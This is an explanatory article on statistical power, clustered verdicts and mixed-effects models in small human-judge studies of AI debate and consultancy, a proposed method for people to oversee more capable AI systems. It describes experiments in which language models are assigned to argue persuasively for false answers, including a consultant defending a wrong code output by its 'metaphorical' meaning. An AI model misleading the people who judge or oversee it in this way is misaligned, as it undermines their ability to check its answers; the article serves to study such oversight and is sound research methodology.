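# Statistical power and clustered data in debate studies with few human judges

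## What debate experiments with human judges measure

In a debate experiment, two advocates argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers score the judge's final choice, the verdict, as right or wrong and compare the share of right verdicts with the share under some other procedure. Interest in the method comes from AI safety, where Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves by letting two systems argue in front of a human judge. The proposal depends on people judging such arguments well, and the experiments testing this are small. Several of the best known used roughly twenty judges, each of whom gave many verdicts, which makes their results harder to interpret than the total number of verdicts suggests.

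### Debate, consultancy and judging without help

A protocol is the full set of rules under which judges receive arguments and give verdicts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a fairly typical debate protocol. Two copies of a language model wrote arguments over three rounds, each seeing only what the other had written in earlier rounds, and the whole transcript could not exceed 900 words. In one version, the judge read the finished transcript. In another, the judge could question either side between rounds, which made no difference to accuracy.

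Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, researchers assign a single advocate an answer to argue for, and that answer is correct half the time. The judge can question this consultant but hears no opposing advocate. A judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Consultants get twice the word allowance of a single debater, so that judges see about the same amount of text under both protocols.

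Consultancy represents a bad case of ordinary human feedback, in which a system argues fluently for a wrong answer and the reviewer cannot tell. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think it is probably a weak baseline for debate because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They would consider it stronger evidence if debate clearly beat a judge who answers without help.

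In that no-help baseline, the judge sees only the question and the candidate answers. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% under consultancy and 88% under debate. The accuracy gap, the difference in the share of correct verdicts between two protocols, is therefore 10 percentage points between debate and consultancy and 28 between debate and no help. The 28-point gap needs careful interpretation because the no-help judges answered a separate batch of 24 questions, while the debate figure comes from 47 others, and Khan and colleagues warn that batches may differ in difficulty.

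"No help" also means different things in different studies. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave all their judges excerpts from a story and a few minutes with the full text, and varied only whether the judges also read arguments. Judges who were free to abstain answered correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments. Judges who can skim the story have less need of arguments, so this result does not flatly contradict the 28-point difference.

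In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each judge for an answer before and after the arguments instead of using a separate group for comparison. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Because the two groups started 10 points apart, the size of debate's lead depends on the measure. These percentages put debate ahead by about 9 points on final accuracy (57.6 minus 48.8) and by about 19 points on change (a gain of 16.3 against a loss of 2.5).

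### Why the judge knows less, and why accuracy is the outcome

A judge who already knows the answer can ignore the arguments, and the experiment then measures the judge's knowledge. Two of the requirements for a debate experiment in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) are therefore that the debaters know more than the judge and that the false answer is plausible. Most human studies meet both with a reading test. The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of comprehension questions about long texts, mostly old science-fiction stories. The advocates read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the short passages they quote. Because the stories are obscure fiction, general knowledge hardly helps. Carro and colleagues instead used scientific and technological developments that few members of the public have heard of, and had a strong language model argue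 both sides.

Irving and Askell also require that the experimenters know the true answer. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a judge was persuaded of the truth. This requirement is awkward because debate is meant to help with questions that nobody can check, so researchers compromise by picking questions that they can check but the judge can't. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that if debate lifts non-experts to expert performance, this is evidence that the same procedure might lift experts beyond their own.

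The answer keys are imperfect. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly and that fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds got right. Even with similar filtering, Michael and colleagues estimated that faulty or ambiguous questions limit judges' accuracy to about 92.5%. At that ceiling, a protocol could exceed consultancy's 74% accuracy by at most 18.5 points, and only if its judges made no avoidable mistakes.

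Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it counts a correct answer the same whether the judge was 55% or 95% sure. Most studies therefore also collect confidence ratings, which are informative. In Khan and colleagues' debates with a fixed transcript, judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Accuracy remains the main measure because it is easy to understand and every study reports it.

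### Why samples stay small

Judging a debate takes time, especially when the judge takes part in it. Judges who only read are fairly quick. In a pilot by Parrish and colleagues, the better-performing half took a median of 73 seconds over the first arguments and 56 over the counter-arguments. In an interactive session, several people, or a person and a model, have to take turns, and someone has to build the platform they use. Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions and needed nearly a year to get from first pilots to final results. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of annotators' time and collected 6,476 verdicts. Only 953 of those belong to the final test, and the rest went into training judges and adjusting the set-up.

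Researchers also deliberately screen out some of the judges they recruit. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 and kept 21 after a test phase, choosing them for agreement with one another and for the quality of their written explanations. Parrish and colleagues hired 32 and kept the best 16. Screening makes sense when each verdict is expensive, but it leaves few judges, and they are not typical people.

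The third constraint applies to human judges but not to language models, which can answer the same question under every protocol without remembering it. A person who has learned the answer to a question cannot judge it again, and one who has seen a debate about a story knows too much to judge another question about that story. After applying this rule, Khan and colleagues found only 200 usable questions for their human experiments, and they set aside 47 for the final test. The 953 test verdicts average about 45 per judge (953 ÷ 21) and about 20 per question (953 ÷ 47).

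Researchers can get around the shortage of human judges in two ways. One is to use language models instead. Kenton and colleagues did this on nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model calls, but the results are about model judges. The other is to recruit many people and give each of them little to judge. Carro and colleagues had 507 participants from an online platform, each of whom saw a single debate or consultancy. This avoids repeated verdicts from one person, but it means the judges have no practice. The 507 participants were also divided among five experimental conditions, which left relatively few in each.

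### A hypothetical study with 20 judges

An invented study can introduce the statistical terms. Twenty judges give 12 verdicts each, for a total of 240. Of these, 120 are given under debate, and 84% of them are right. The other 120 are given under consultancy, and 74% of them are right. The percentages are those Michael and colleagues reported for human advocates, but the counts are made up. For now, we treat the verdicts as independent.

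| | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 120 | 101 | 84% | 3.3 points |
| Consultancy | 120 | 89 | 74% | 4.0 points |
| Accuracy gap | | | 10 points | 5.2 points |

If researchers ran this study many times, the gap would vary, at 10 points in one run and perhaps 4 or 15 in the next. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a share *p* of right verdicts among *n* independent ones, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This gives √(0.84 × 0.16 / 120) = 0.033 under debate and √(0.74 × 0.26 / 120) = 0.040 under consultancy. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.033² + 0.040²) = 0.052, or 5.2 points.

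A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here it is 10 ± 10.2, or from about 0 to about 20 points. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in 95% of repeated studies. This one is wide enough to be compatible both with a debate protocol that hardly helps and with one that removes most of the errors judges make under consultancy.

The p-value is calculated on the opposite assumption, that the two protocols are equally good. It is the probability that chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. A gap of 10 points is 1.92 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.055. Researchers usually set a threshold of 0.05 beforehand and call a result statistically significant if the p-value falls below it, so the invented study narrowly misses significance. If one more debate verdict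 had been right, 102 instead of 101, the p-value would have been about 0.036 and the result would have been significant. One verdict is too small a difference to justify concluding that debate does not work in the first case and that it works in the second.

Statistical power is the probability that a study yields a significant result when a gap of a stated size exists. If debate really were 10 points better, at 84% against 74%, a study of this size would detect the gap about 48% of the time. If the true gap were 5 points, at 79% against 74%, the power would be about 15%.

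Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. Carro and colleagues planned for this power at a significance threshold of 0.05 and calculated that they needed at least 200 participants. That minimum depends on the size of the effect they wanted to detect, which was whether a judge's prior belief changes how well each protocol works. They assumed a medium effect by the conventions of psychology. For right-or-wrong verdicts with accuracy near 50%, this assumption means that group averages typically differ by 12.5 percentage points from what the separate effects of protocol and belief would predict (calculated as their effect size of 0.25 times a standard deviation of 50 points). This is a large difference, and a study planned around it could easily miss a smaller one.

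### Which judges and which questions

The calculation of the 5.2 points did not depend on who gave which verdict. The result would be the same if each of the 20 judges gave six verdicts under debate and six under consultancy, if ten judges gave all the debate verdicts and the other ten gave all the consultancy verdicts, or if 240 people gave one verdict each. It would also be the same whether the study used 12 questions or 240. These studies do not seem equally informative, which is a reason to doubt the calculation.

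How much it matters depends on what the result is taken to show. A narrow claim is that these 20 judges were right more often under debate on these questions, and would be again if they repeated the experiment with no memory of the first time. For that claim, 5.2 points is a reasonable standard error and may be slightly too large, since the repeat would use the same easy and hard questions.

Researchers almost always run debate experiments to learn about more people than the few who take part. Irving and Askell wanted to know how well people judge by default, whether good judges can be told from bad ones, and whether the ability to judge carries over from one domain to another. The published samples cover the relevant people and domains unevenly. Most of Michael and colleagues' participants belonged to a university debating team, and Michael notes in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the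 result covers only one domain.

Debate's measured advantage over consultancy can depend considerably on who judges. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to assess claims about COVID-19 and found debate 10 points ahead of consultancy overall, but 15 points ahead among judges whose prior beliefs were mainstream. A study with the same protocol but more of those judges would have reported a larger gap. Questions also vary, and a batch of 47 may happen to include several on which the truth is easy to defend. When a study's results are generalized to new judges and new questions, this variation adds uncertainty, and a calculation that treats all 240 verdicts as independent can leave much of it out.

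## Why verdicts from the same judge or question are not independent

Two verdicts are independent if learning that one is right does not change the odds that the other is. Verdicts from the same judge are rarely independent, because someone who is right on eleven questions is probably a good judge and will probably be right on the twelfth. Verdicts on the same question are rarely independent either, because a false answer that is easy to defend will mislead several judges. Statisticians call a group of verdicts that share a judge or a question a cluster. Clustering usually makes an accuracy gap less certain than it would be with the same number of independent verdicts, although in one common design it can make the gap more certain.

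### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variation in verdicts that lies between clusters. A verdict scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong has a total variance of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average accuracy. If the clusters are judges, and judge *j* is right with probability *p*ⱼ in the long run, then

ρ = Var(*p*ⱼ) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

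In the invented study with 20 judges, average accuracy is 79%, so the total variance is 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.166. If the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, ρ is 0.13² / 0.166, or about 0.1. ρ is also the correlation between two verdicts from the same judge. It would be 0 if all judges were equally accurate, and 1 if each judge were either always right or always wrong.

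Suppose a judge gives *m* verdicts, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum consists of the *m* separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs:

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the judge's average, which is (σ²/*m*)[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. Averaging over *k* judges who work separately divides this by *k*. With independent verdicts the result would have been σ²/(*km*), so clustering has multiplied the variance by

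1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

This factor is the design effect. Dividing the actual number of verdicts by it gives the effective number, which is the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative.

The design effect applies directly to one version of the invented study, in which ten judges give all the debate verdicts and ten others give all the consultancy verdicts. Each judge gives 12 verdicts, so *m* − 1 is 11. We multiply the standard error for independent verdicts, 5.2 points, by the square root of the design effect.

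| ρ | Spread of judges' true accuracy (standard deviation) | Design effect | Effective number of verdicts (of 240) | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 points | 1.55 | 155 | 6.5 points | −3 to 23 |
| 0.1 | 13 points | 2.10 | 114 | 7.6 points | −5 to 25 |
| 0.2 | 18 points | 3.20 | 75 | 9.3 points | −8 to 28 |

Even a ρ of 0.05 reduces the study's effective number of verdicts by about a third. Each additional verdict from the same judges adds less information, because the effective number approaches *k*/ρ as *m* grows. With 20 judges and a ρ of 0.1, it cannot exceed 200, however many verdicts they give. Uneven workloads reduce the effective number further. If judge *i* gives *m*ᵢ verdicts, the *m* in the formula becomes Σ*m*ᵢ²/Σ*m*ᵢ, which exceeds the ordinary average whenever some judges give more verdicts than others.

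It is hard to say which row of the table is realistic for debate. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between raters accounted for 15% of the variance, differences between faces for 26%, and particular raters' preferences for particular faces for 33%. Taste in faces is a poor guide to accuracy in judging arguments, but these figures suggest that values of 0.1 or 0.2 are not unreasonably high.

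Results from the debate studies hint that verdicts from the same judge are not independent. Michael and colleagues report that their two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, compared with 84% for the whole group. If every judge had the same 84% chance of being right, two judges named in advance would get all 36 right about 0.2% of the time (0.84³⁶). However, these two were picked afterwards as the best of as many as 19, which makes luck a much more plausible explanation.

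### What verdicts can have in common

Verdicts can cluster by question and story as well as by judge. Michael and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their significance tests assume independent debates, although they drew several questions from each story and held several debates on some of the questions. They support the analysis with robustness checks in an appendix. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, but different judges had questions about the same story, and a confusing plot may have misled all of them.

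Judges who read the same finished transcript see the same quotations and mistakes, in addition to sharing a question. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence. If ten people had judged one of those transcripts, all ten would have lacked that evidence. In interactive sessions, each judge gets a separate transcript, which removes this source of dependence but not the others.

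Verdicts also cluster by debater, because a persuasive debater influences every verdict in his or her debates. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the same 19 people argued and judged, so one person could affect some verdicts as a judge and others as an advocate. Carro and colleagues used a single language model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters and for the consultant. All their verdicts therefore share one advocate, and no reanalysis of the data can show how much the results would differ with another model.

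Judges who deliberate together are the clearest case. In one condition, Carro and colleagues had two to four people discuss a debate for three to ten minutes, and they used tests that treat each room as a cluster. If a room of four always ended in agreement, ρ would be 1 and the design effect 4, so the four verdicts would count as one. Partial agreement also reduces the effective number of verdicts. When Carro and colleagues ran the discussion with panels of three copies of a language model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority only 8%, which makes the verdicts within a panel more alike.

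These clusters can be nested or crossed. They are nested if each cluster of one kind falls entirely within a cluster of another. Carro and colleagues' participants each judged one debate on one of ten general topics, so participants are nested within topics. The researchers used a paired test that treats participants as independent to check whether debate raised accuracy. This is reasonable in that no participant judged more than one debate, but it does not account for the possibility that debate worked well on a few of the ten topics and poorly on the rest.

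In a crossed design, several judges each assess several of the same questions, so every verdict belongs to both a judge cluster and a question cluster. The final test by Khan and colleagues has this structure, with about 45 verdicts per judge and 20 per question. The analysis needs to allow for both kinds of cluster. Judd and colleagues report that some published studies analyse crossed data as if every participant had received different items. This ignores variation between the items and can produce far too many false positives.

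### When each judge serves under both protocols

The design effects in the table are for studies in which each judge works under only one protocol. The design effect of 2.1 would therefore be wrong if each of the 20 judges instead gave six verdicts under debate and six under consultancy.

One judge might be right 90% of the time under debate and 80% under consultancy, and another 75% and 65%. They differ in skill by 15 points, but both have a gap of 10 points between debate and consultancy. Subtracting each judge's consultancy accuracy from their debate accuracy removes this difference in skill. A third judge, right 90% of the time under debate and 65% under consultancy, has a gap of 25 points, and the subtraction does not remove differences in the gap. The precision of the estimated average gap therefore depends on how much the gap varies from judge to judge.

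To put this in a formula, let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts from one judge under the same protocol, and ρ′ the correlation between two verdicts from one judge under different protocols. If each judge gives *a* verdicts under each, the variance of the gap is the variance for independent verdicts multiplied by

1 + (*a* − 1)ρ − *a*ρ′.

The subtracted part is the covariance between a judge's two averages. If all judges have the same gap, ρ′ equals ρ and the factor shrinks to 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.1, the standard error is then 5.2 × √0.9, or about 5.0 points. This is slightly smaller than the standard error for independent verdicts and well below the 7.6 points in the table.

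If judges differ in how much debate helps them, ρ′ is lower than ρ. With ρ at 0.1 and ρ′ at 0.05, the factor is 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 and the standard error is 5.7 points. These correlations imply that the gap varies across judges with a standard deviation of about 13 points. So even when debate helps some judges far more than others, the study loses much less precision than the simple design effect implies.

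Judd and colleagues therefore recommend testing every participant under both conditions where feasible. However, experience under one condition can affect performance under the other. Michael and colleagues told judges the correct answer after each session so that they could learn from their mistakes. They also began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, so judges could have had months of practice before their first consultancy. If practice helps, this would favor consultancy, and debate's true advantage may be larger than reported. The mix of participants also differed between protocols, so differences in general skill cancel only partly in their data.

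### The variance of the gap in a crossed design

Questions behave in the same way as judges. If every question appears equally often under both protocols, its general difficulty cancels, but debate may still help more on some questions than on others. For a balanced crossed design, the variance of the estimated gap is

Var(gap) = τ²_J/*J* + τ²_Q/*Q* + residual/*N*.

The symbols have the following meanings:

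- *J* is the number of judges, *Q* the number of questions and *N* the total number of verdicts, half of them under each protocol.
- τ²_J is the variance of the true gap between judges. If τ_J is 10 points and the average gap is 10 points, about two thirds of judges have a true gap between 0 and 20.
- τ²_Q is the variance of the true gap between questions.
- The residual is four times the variance that remains in a single verdict once we know the judge, the question and the protocol. The four comes from splitting the verdicts. Each protocol has *N*/2 of them, and the variances of the two averages add up.

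This formula is a rearrangement of one that Judd and colleagues give for the counterbalanced design, in which every participant responds to every item once, under one condition, and the researchers vary which items fall under which condition. The design suits debate experiments because nobody can judge the same question twice. If some judges or questions appear mostly under one protocol, differences in skill and difficulty no longer cancel, and the formula needs extra terms.

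The invented study fits this design if its 20 judges all answer the same 12 questions. Suppose that debate raises accuracy by 40 points on a quarter of all questions and makes no difference on the rest. The average gap is then 10 points, and τ²_Q is 0.4² × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.03, a standard deviation of about 17 points. Let τ_J be 10 points, so that τ²_J is 0.01. Let the remaining variance of a single verdict be 0.13, out of a total of about 0.16, so that the residual is 0.52. The variance of the gap is

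0.01/20 + 0.03/12 + 0.52/240 = 0.0005 + 0.0025 + 0.0022 = 0.0052,

which gives a standard error of 7.2 points. The largest contribution comes from the questions. Recruiting more judges for the same 12 questions reduces the other two terms and leaves that one untouched.

| Judges | Verdicts | Judge term | Question term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 7.2 points |
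| 50 | 600 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 6.0 points |
| 200 | 2,400 | 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 5.3 points |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.0025 | 0 | 5.0 points |

With ten times as many judges, the standard error falls by only about a quarter. Even with unlimited judges, a study of 12 such questions would detect a true gap of 10 points only about half the time (10/5.0 = 2.0 standard errors, against a threshold of 1.96). Likewise, adding questions cannot remove the judge term, and how to divide a budget between judges and questions depends on the sizes of τ_J and τ_Q.

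According to Judd and colleagues, many researchers are surprised to learn that a study can lack adequate power no matter how many participants it has. They cite a meta-analysis of research on judging deception, which is somewhat like judging a debate. The average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to judge.

### Are the questions a sample, or the whole subject?

The classic argument for including the question term comes from psychology. Herbert H. Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) examined experiments in which people respond to words or sentences. Researchers treated their participants as a random sample and checked that an effect was large compared with the variation between people. But they treated the words as fixed, as though no other words existed, and still drew conclusions about language in general.

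Clark objected that words, like people, have their peculiarities. An effect found with 20 words may come from three or four odd ones, and might not appear with another 20. Testing more people on the original words doesn't help rule this out. The same argument applies to the questions in a debate study.

Clark's remedy combined two tests. The first, *F*₁, compares the effect with variation between participants, and the second, *F*₂, compares it with variation between items. A conservative overall statistic is

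min *F*′ = *F*₁*F*₂ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂).

Suppose a debate study with 20 judges and 12 questions obtained 5.0 on both tests. Each result would be significant on its own, since the thresholds are about 4.4 and 4.8, but the combined statistic would be only 2.5, below its threshold of about 4.2. Passing both tests separately is therefore not enough to show that a gap would persist with new judges and new questions together. Researchers now usually fit a mixed-effects model, which allows for both sources of variation at once.

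Clark also pointed out that the problem disappears if each participant receives different items. Differences between items then become part of the differences between participants, which an ordinary analysis accounts for. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* confirms this with modern multilevel models. This solution is hard to use in debate studies because it requires so many questions. The invented study would need 240, more than the 200 that Khan and colleagues could find.

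Some researchers disagreed that items always need this treatment, and *A Further Look at the "Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* (Raaijmakers, 2003) discusses the most common objections. One reply to Clark is correct when a researcher claims only that debate helped on these 12 questions. The researcher can then leave out τ²_Q/*Q*, because a repeat of the study would use the same questions. In the worked example, this lowers the standard error from 7.2 to 5.2 points. The narrower claim makes sense when the researcher is interested only in those items, such as the questions on a particular licensing exam. It seldom makes sense in debate research, because the test questions are meant to represent other questions.

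Whether experimental control makes the question term unnecessary depends on what the researchers control. Using every question under both protocols accounts for differences in difficulty, but it does not help if the protocol makes a difference on only some of the questions. Raaijmakers addresses this case specifically, and the example with one question in four illustrates it. Researchers can reduce τ²_Q by choosing very similar questions, but Judd and colleagues point out that the conclusion then extends only to questions of that type. Likewise, choosing similar judges limits the conclusion to judges of that type.

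### The New York University code-debate pilots

Two small pilots at New York University show how much can depend on a single question. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to test debate with a wider expertise gap than reading comprehension provides. People who could not program saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. They had a search engine and help from either two language models arguing for opposite answers or one acting as a consultant.

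Each pilot had five judges, all of whom had already worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. Every judge saw the same four questions, two under debate and two under consultancy, which gave ten verdicts per protocol. In the first pilot, with GPT-4 Turbo arguing, judges were right in all 10 consultancies and in 8 of 10 debates, and both wrong verdicts were on the same question.

In the raw results, debate did 20 percentage points worse. Exact 95% confidence intervals, which suit small counts better than intervals based on standard errors, are 44% to 97% for 8 out of 10 and 69% to 100% for 10 out of 10. These intervals, calculated from the published counts and treating verdicts as independent, overlap widely.

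Fisher's exact test gives a p-value for the difference. Given two errors among the 20 verdicts, the probability that both would fall under debate by chance is 10/20 × 9/19 = 0.237. Both errors falling under consultancy would be equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.47. A difference this large would turn up almost half the time if the two protocols were equally good.

Fisher's test still treats the 20 verdicts as independent. We can avoid this by calculating one gap per judge or one gap per question, and then testing whether the average gap differs from zero. Both errors were on the same question, which each judge saw once, so two different judges made them. Those two judges each got one of their two debates wrong, which gives them a gap of −50 points, and the other three have a gap of 0. A *t*-test on these five gaps gives a p-value of about 0.18. Among the four questions,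 three have a gap of 0 and one has a large negative gap. Whatever the size of that gap, the average is exactly one standard error from zero, and the p-value is about 0.39. The evidence against debate looks stronger when we count by judges than by questions because the errors are spread over two judges but come from a single question, without which judges would have been right every time under both protocols.

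The question on which the errors clustered showed a function that appears to convert a number to another base. Converting 8 to base 3 gives 22, one of the two answer choices. But the function as printed subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it, so it returns 222, the other choice. An advocate could defend 22 by explaining what such code normally does, and a judge who cannot program would find this hard to rebut. This is a plausible explanation for the clustering, but chance could also explain it. If the ten debates had been split 3, 3, 2 and 2 across four questions, two errors placed at random among the debates would land on the same question 18% of the time (8 of the 45 possible pairs).

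The second pilot used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus. Debate again scored 8 out of 10, and consultancy scored 9. Together, the two pilots give 16 out of 20 for debate and 19 out of 20 for consultancy. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.34 for this difference, again assuming the verdicts are independent. Two sets of four questions are too few to show much about how the gap varies between questions.

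The postmortem does not treat the pilots as a negative result for debate, for a reason unrelated to sample size. The experiment was meant to represent a capable system that can mislead a person who knows much less, but high accuracy under consultancy showed that the models were not misleading anyone. In the second pilot, judges on average gave the correct answer a probability of 87.5% when the consultant argued against it, and only about 66% when the consultant argued for it. The dishonest advocates contradicted themselves, conceded the point or, in the case of Claude 3 Opus, refused to argue for a false answer if the instructions hinted at deception. One consultant defended a wrong output by appealing to the code's "metaphorical" meaning.

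This objection is fair, and would have been equally fair if debate had scored 10 out of 10. Consultancy's perfect score in the first pilot also meant that debate could at best have tied with it, however many judges and questions of that difficulty the researchers added.

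## Mixed-effects models of judges' verdicts

For the code-debate pilots, we had to count either by judge or by question, and the p-value depended on the choice. A mixed-effects model avoids this choice. It is a regression that estimates the protocol's average effect while letting both judges and questions vary at random. It can also handle uneven workloads, which are common in debate studies. With few judges, the model can be hard to fit and its p-values unreliable. Both problems are relevant to the best-known human result, the 2023 experiment at New York University by Michael and colleagues.

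### Building the model term by term

The model predicts the probability *p* of a right verdict. Adding effects in percentage points can give impossible predictions. If average accuracy is 84%, a judge 20 points better than average would be right 104% of the time. Statisticians therefore add effects on the log-odds scale. The log-odds, *L*, are the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). An accuracy of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 74% to 1.05, 84% to 1.66 and 99% to 4.60. To convert back, we use *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)), which always lies between 0 and 1.

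The simplest version has only the protocol:

*L* = β₀ + β₁*x*,

where *x* is 1 under debate and 0 under consultancy. With accuracies of 84% and 74%, β₀ is 1.05 and β₁ is 1.66 − 1.05 = 0.61. β₁ is a fixed effect, a single value that applies to everyone. This version is ordinary logistic regression, and it still treats the verdicts as independent.

Next we add a term for the judge and one for the question:

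*L* = β₀ + β₁*x* + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ.

A good judge *j* has a positive *u*ⱼ, and an easy question *i* has a positive *v*ᵢ. These terms are random intercepts. The model assumes that judges' skills follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates its variance, rather than estimating a separate skill for each of 20 judges. This allows conclusions about judges who were not in the study.

Finally, debate may help some judges more than others, and work better on some questions than on others:

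*L* = β₀ + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ + (β₁ + *s*ⱼ + *t*ᵢ)*x*.

The new terms *s*ⱼ and *t*ᵢ are random slopes. Their variances correspond to τ²_J and τ²_Q, the variation in the true gap, but are on the log-odds scale instead of in percentage points. The full model also includes correlations between intercepts and slopes, one for judges and one for questions. Good judges, for example, may have less to gain from debate.

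If every judge works under both protocols, differences in general skill do not create a gap between the protocols, so leaving out the intercepts *u*ⱼ mostly reduces power. But a gap can arise if debate affects some judges differently from others. If the sample happens to include several judges whom debate helps, an analyst who leaves out the slopes *s*ⱼ will mistake the resulting gap for an effect on judges in general.

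A study's design limits which terms researchers can estimate. If each judge works under only one protocol, researchers can't tell how much debate helped that judge, so the model can have a judge intercept but no judge slope. If each judge gives one verdict under each protocol, researchers still can't distinguish a judge slope from luck. In Carro and colleagues' study, individual participants each gave a final verdict on only one debate or consultancy, so a model of those verdicts needs no participant term, but it does need an intercept and a protocol slope for each of the ten topics.

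### Partial pooling

A judge who gets four verdicts out of four right has a raw accuracy of 100%, but nobody should expect perfection from that judge in future. The model combines the judge's record with what it has estimated about judges in general, which statisticians call partial pooling. For a model with judge intercepts only, the estimate of *u*ⱼ satisfies

*u*ⱼ = σ² × (right verdicts − right verdicts expected at that skill),

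where σ² is the variance of skill between judges. The table applies this formula to three invented records, using the values that Michael and colleagues estimated for human debates, an average log-odds of 1.8 (86%) and a judge variance of 0.2.

| Judge's record | Raw accuracy | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 right | 100% | 87% |
| 18 of 18 right | 100% | 90% |
| 9 of 18 right | 50% | 73% |

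If a judge gets four out of four verdicts right, the estimate of that judge's accuracy stays close to the average of 86%. Eighteen out of eighteen raises the estimate further, but it remains well below 100%, because exceptional judges are rare when the variance between judges is 0.2. With a larger variance, each judge's estimate would be closer to their raw record.

### From log-odds back to percentage points

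The accuracy gap that corresponds to a given β₁ depends on the starting accuracy. An increase of 0.7 in the log-odds raises accuracy from 50% to 67% (17 points), from 75% to 86% (11 points), or from 90% to 95% (5 points). Two judges with the same slope can therefore have quite different gaps in percentage points, and the gap will be smaller in a study with easy questions even if debate has the same effect on the log-odds.

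A second complication is that β₁ describes a judge of average skill facing an average question. Eager and Roy (2017), in *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible*, point out that this matters in logistic models but not in linear ones. The conversion from log-odds to percentages is nonlinear, so the accuracy of a judge of average skill differs from the mean accuracy across all judges.

In the New York University study, Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 act as a consultant. In their model, the coefficient for this protocol relative to human debate is 0.0. Taken alone, this suggests that judges did equally well under both, although raw accuracy was 80% with the AI consultant and 84% in human debate. But the estimated variance between judges with the AI consultant is large, at 3.0 on the log-odds scale (0.2 for general skill plus 2.8 for that protocol). A judge of average skill would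 be right 86% of the time with the AI consultant, but the average accuracy across judges who vary this much is only about 77%.

Researchers who want an accuracy gap from a logistic model therefore need to average its predictions over judges and questions. They draw many hypothetical judges and questions from the estimated distributions, calculate each combination's accuracy under both protocols, and subtract one protocol's average from the other's. Repeating this for many plausible values of the coefficients and variances gives an interval for the gap in percentage points.

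### How many random effects to include

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argue that researchers testing a hypothesis should fit the maximal model, which includes every random intercept and slope the design allows. They simulated experiments in which 24 people responded to 12 or 24 items, with each person and each item appearing in both conditions. There was no true average difference between the conditions, so a sound test at the 0.05 threshold should give a significant result in about 5% of experiments. The rate for models with only random intercepts was 44% with 12 items and 50% with 24, compared with about 6% for maximal models.

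The maximal model can reduce statistical power. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) measured this loss in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*. In their main simulations, 50 people responded to 20 items under both conditions. When the true effect did not vary between people or items, the maximal model detected it 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the model with intercepts alone. The maximal model also produced false positives 3% of the time, below the 5% allowed.

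Matuschek and colleagues recommend starting from the maximal model and removing random effects one at a time, as long as the fit does not become significantly worse. They use a lenient significance threshold of 0.2, which keeps a term in the model even when the evidence for it is modest. In their simulations, this procedure gained power when the slopes varied little, and its false positive rate stayed close to the highest rate they saw for the maximal model. The relative gain in power was larger with 30 people and 10 items.

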